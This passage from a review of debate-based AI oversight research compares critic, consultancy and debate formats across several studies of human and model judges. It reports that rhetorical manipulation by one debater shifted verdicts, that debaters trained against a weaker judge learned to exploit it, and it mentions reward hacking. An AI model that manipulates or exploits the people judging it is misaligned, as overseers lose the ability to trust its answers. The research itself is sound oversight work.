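Because the conditions failed together, the experiment can't show that each is necessary. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings support a hypothesis, not a law, and that they can't fully separate the conditions from the models' general ability. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported no meaningful benefit in tests that paired GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. That result fits the idea that weak pairings gain nothing, though some of the tasks were different.

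In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critic scored within three points of the critic itself. They would have scored about the same by copying it, so their own contribution is less clear than the checking rates suggest.

The researchers then gave the programming transcripts from the first pairing to a judge as strong as the debaters. In a separate test, they kept the original judge but removed four instructions: to work through an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to demand a concrete failing input before calling a solution wrong, and to lean towards "right" when in doubt.

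| What the judge reads | Original judge | Original judge, simpler instructions | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

With a critic, the score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 however the researchers changed the judge, while the scores without a critic varied. The critic's ability therefore seems to have limited the score, and a developer who relied on this method would need another way to catch the critic's mistakes. The gpt-oss and Qwen critics also came from the same model families as the judges, so critic and judge may miss the same mistakes.

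### Removing the rebuttals

In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time, and their scores didn't differ measurably. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening speech. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants one label per task can ask for an answer, have an independent critic check it once, and give the judge the answer and the critique.

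A second consultant was not an effective substitute for a critic. When two consultants each solved a programming task and defended their own solution, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points in the stronger Qwen pairing (p = 0.24) and fell by 5.6 points in the weaker one (p = 0.003).

These results concern labels rather than training, so the experiment couldn't detect whether replies that never change a verdict still teach the debaters something. It also provides little evidence about lying. The proposer wasn't assigned to defend an error it knew about, which is the situation cross-examination and recursion were designed for. The critic was free to agree, which made it closer to a second reader than to the opponent in the 2018 proposal.

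### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people who already had views on the topic, unlike judges who are asked about a story they have never seen. The test used 121 claims about COVID-19 that scientific articles support or contradict, such as one comparing home-made cloth masks with surgical ones. The researchers chose 34 people who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates.

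Each judge said whether a claim was true, then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o and answered again. Judges could ask questions in both formats. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side. The models could cite reference sources that the judges couldn't read, so the debaters still had private evidence even though the claims were about the real world.

Across 448 sessions of each kind, judges' final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy (p < 0.01). Accuracy had started 1.8 points higher in the debate sessions, so the gap widened by about eight points. Most of that increase came from judges with mainstream views. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy was 4.7 points and not significant (p = 0.2).

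Debate's main advantage was that judges who began with the right answer were less likely to be misled than when they heard a lone consultant. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of these judges were still right at the end. A consultant arguing for the right answer also led 74.7% of judges who began with the wrong one to change it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, also removed the private sources. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (life built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The study recruited 507 people across five conditions, each of whom judged a single debate or consultancy. About half began with a false general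 belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

The researchers also made debaters keep to one general view of the subject. They feared that a model reluctant to defend a falsehood would otherwise use vague wording to move towards its opponent's position. OpenAI's team had wanted debaters to commit to one meaning for a similar reason. The researchers applied their rule to every debate, so its effect is unknown.

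| Study | Judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | people, mainstream views | debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| | | consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| | people, sceptics | debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| | | consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | people | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
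| | | consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| | GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy rose significantly after debate (p = 0.028) and fell slightly, but not significantly, after consultancy. These separate before-and-after tests aren't by themselves evidence that the formats differ. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was 8.9 points higher than the consultancy group's and not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

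Language models had usually learned the relevant facts in training, so their accuracy started high and had more room to fall. Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 and harmed Gemma 3 4B. It also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, but the drop was just short of significant (p = 0.068). When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy further, from 13% to 8%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less well when it must overturn a belief. They also suspect that the gap in ability between debater and judge can be too small or too large, but they didn't vary it directly.

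The researchers also tested ways of combining judges. Weighting people's votes by their confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028). Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges switched to the majority's answer whether or not it was right.

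### Changing only the style of one side's speeches

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, kept the case and the opponent's speeches fixed and rewrote one debater's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. Each debate was about who committed the crime in one of four short detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, in six alternating turns of scene-setting, argument and rebuttal. Judges again saw the debate but not the story, and the debate had no verified quotes.

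The researchers changed how a debater argued in four ways: having it keep returning to facts from its opening, add a supporting reason and many more words, reason fallaciously, or write in legal and forensic jargon. They applied each change sometimes to the honest side and sometimes to the dishonest side, to separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

Across 369 judges, who each saw one debate, the manipulations moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single manipulations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant alone. Because Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six model judges the intended way and none the other way, the figure does not measure the effect of what ordinary debaters do.

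The published percentages imply that judges were right in about 52% of all the debates and 51% of the unmanipulated ones, barely better than guessing, so rhetoric alone doesn't explain the low accuracy. The researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often blamed, which made the task hard. The study had no consultancy or answer-only condition, so it is unknown whether debate helped with these stories.

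Only 88 of the 297 judges in manipulated debates correctly named the manipulated side afterwards. Those 88 had sided with it less often than the other judges (48% against 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit. Honest debaters used the same tricks, so judges couldn't tell who was right just by noticing a trick.

The two 2026 studies also differ in how often confident judges were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people's verdicts after debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when judges were at least 75% confident. In the detective debates, judges who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Bowman and Lanham's plan to leave doubtful debates undecided depends on judges knowing when they are in doubt, which they seem to do for some material but not all.

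### Set questions for the judge

Liu and colleagues propose that judges work through a fixed checklist before deciding: how well the evidence supports each side, whether the logic is valid, and whether each debater has answered the other's objections. They take the idea from research on courtroom judges and from scoring sheets in competitive debating. The debate would stay in prose, and the judge's task would be structured instead.

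They haven't tested this, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Debatrix* (2024) had a language model analyse debates speech by speech and along several dimensions, and it predicted the winners better than a model given only the raw speeches. But the winner of an ordinary debate is whoever argued better, even if their answer was false. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, instructions to check and be sceptical lowered the smaller judge's score in consultancy by about eight points. In a sample of debates where that judge had overruled both participants, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes.

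In the detective study, judges whose explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Most of the judges who relied on physical evidence had read the two easier stories. They did much better than the other judges in one of those stories (85% against 25%) and slightly worse in the other (63% against 76%). A question that directs judges to physical evidence would therefore have helped with one plot.

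Barnes argued for structured debate because the debaters know where the mistake is and the judge doesn't. Unlike recursion, a list of questions that is the same for every debate makes no use of that knowledge. It may protect judges from long speeches and jargon, but it can't help them decide which of two physicists' objections to look into.

### What single changes did

The table collects comparisons of single features, including those from 2024.

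| Feature changed | Study | Judges | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, one to six | Khan and colleagues | models | most accurate after one or two |
| Rounds, one or three | Kenton and colleagues | models | no significant difference |
| Rounds, one or two | Arnesen and colleagues | model | no difference, with debaters trained separately for each length |
| Speeches after the critic's opening | Elasky and colleagues | models | no measurable difference |
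| Judge's questions | Khan and colleagues | people and models | none for people; slightly worse for models |
| Judge's questions | Elasky and colleagues | model | no significant difference in a preliminary run |
| Turn order, simultaneous or sequential | Kenton and colleagues | models | no significant difference |
| Turn order, honest side first or second | Liu and colleagues | people | 63% right when first, 41% when second, but in different stories |
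| Positions, assigned or chosen | Kenton and colleagues | models | with chosen answers and a hidden article, consultancy beat debate overall; debate was better when the chosen answer was wrong |
| Hidden passage or shared information | Kenton and colleagues | models | with a hidden passage, debate helped all but the weakest judge; without one, results ranged from better to worse |
| A critic, present or absent | Elasky and colleagues | models | 7 to 16 points better in three pairings; no measurable effect in two |
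| Style of one side's speeches | Liu and colleagues | people | 8.6 points towards the manipulated side |
| Discussion after the debate | Carro and colleagues | people | no significant difference |

Some rows isolate the effect of the format change better than others. In the detective study, the honest side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the honest side spoke first, and 51% and 29% where it spoke second. Differences between the plots may therefore explain the 22-point gap. The hidden-passage row compares different sets of questions, and the row on chosen positions is based on regrouping existing debates, not on new ones.

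The null results on rounds all come from model judges, so they may not hold for people.

### Why accuracy can't be compared across studies

People who judged human debates in 2023 about a story they couldn't read were right 84% of the time, and people who judged claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time. The difference doesn't show that the 2023 rules were better, because the two groups began with different knowledge. Nearly all the 2023 judges began close to 50–50 and could learn the answer only from quotes, while the COVID-19 judges began at 63% and had opinions of their own. Comparing gains instead of final accuracy is also unfair, because a judge who has read nothing has more room to improve.

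The questions also differ in how hard the experimenters made them and in how reliable the official answers are. Debaters range from undergraduates to Claude Opus 4.5. Macro-F1 and accuracy are different measures, so a macro-F1 of 0.83 doesn't mean 83% accuracy.

The gap between debate and consultancy depends on which form of consultancy the researchers used. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same form as ordinary use, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. A model in ordinary use is usually right more than half the time, so debate's ten-point advantage over an assigned consultant may overstate the advantage a user would see.

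### A baseline or an absolute standard

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael argues that researchers should test debate against a baseline to know whether it is working. A developer choosing between two training methods needs to know which is better, and can't tell from a high accuracy alone. Carro and colleagues' Gemini 3 Flash judge was right 96% of the time after debate, above the 90% that OpenAI's team had aimed for, but it had been right 93% of the time before debate.

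Barnes preferred a high standard of reliability, because experiments that aim only to beat a baseline tend to be shallow. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Irving said this standard set her trials apart from some later ones. The standard also accounts for a worry OpenAI's team had in 2019, that a model trained to win would seek out whatever lies still worked.

Early training results partly support each position. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) compared with standard training on an AI model's feedback. A method can therefore beat its baseline and still leave the judge open to exploitation, so a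 comparison with consultancy can't replace a test of how often a determined liar wins.

The 2026 studies of people didn't use the well-trained judges that Barnes wanted. Judges in the detective study had one short practice round and then saw a single debate, and those in Carro and colleagues' study also judged only one. This design prevents one debate from influencing the next, but it measures how newcomers judge on a first attempt. Even practice may not be enough, since the NYU judges of 2023 had months of it and still made some confident mistakes.
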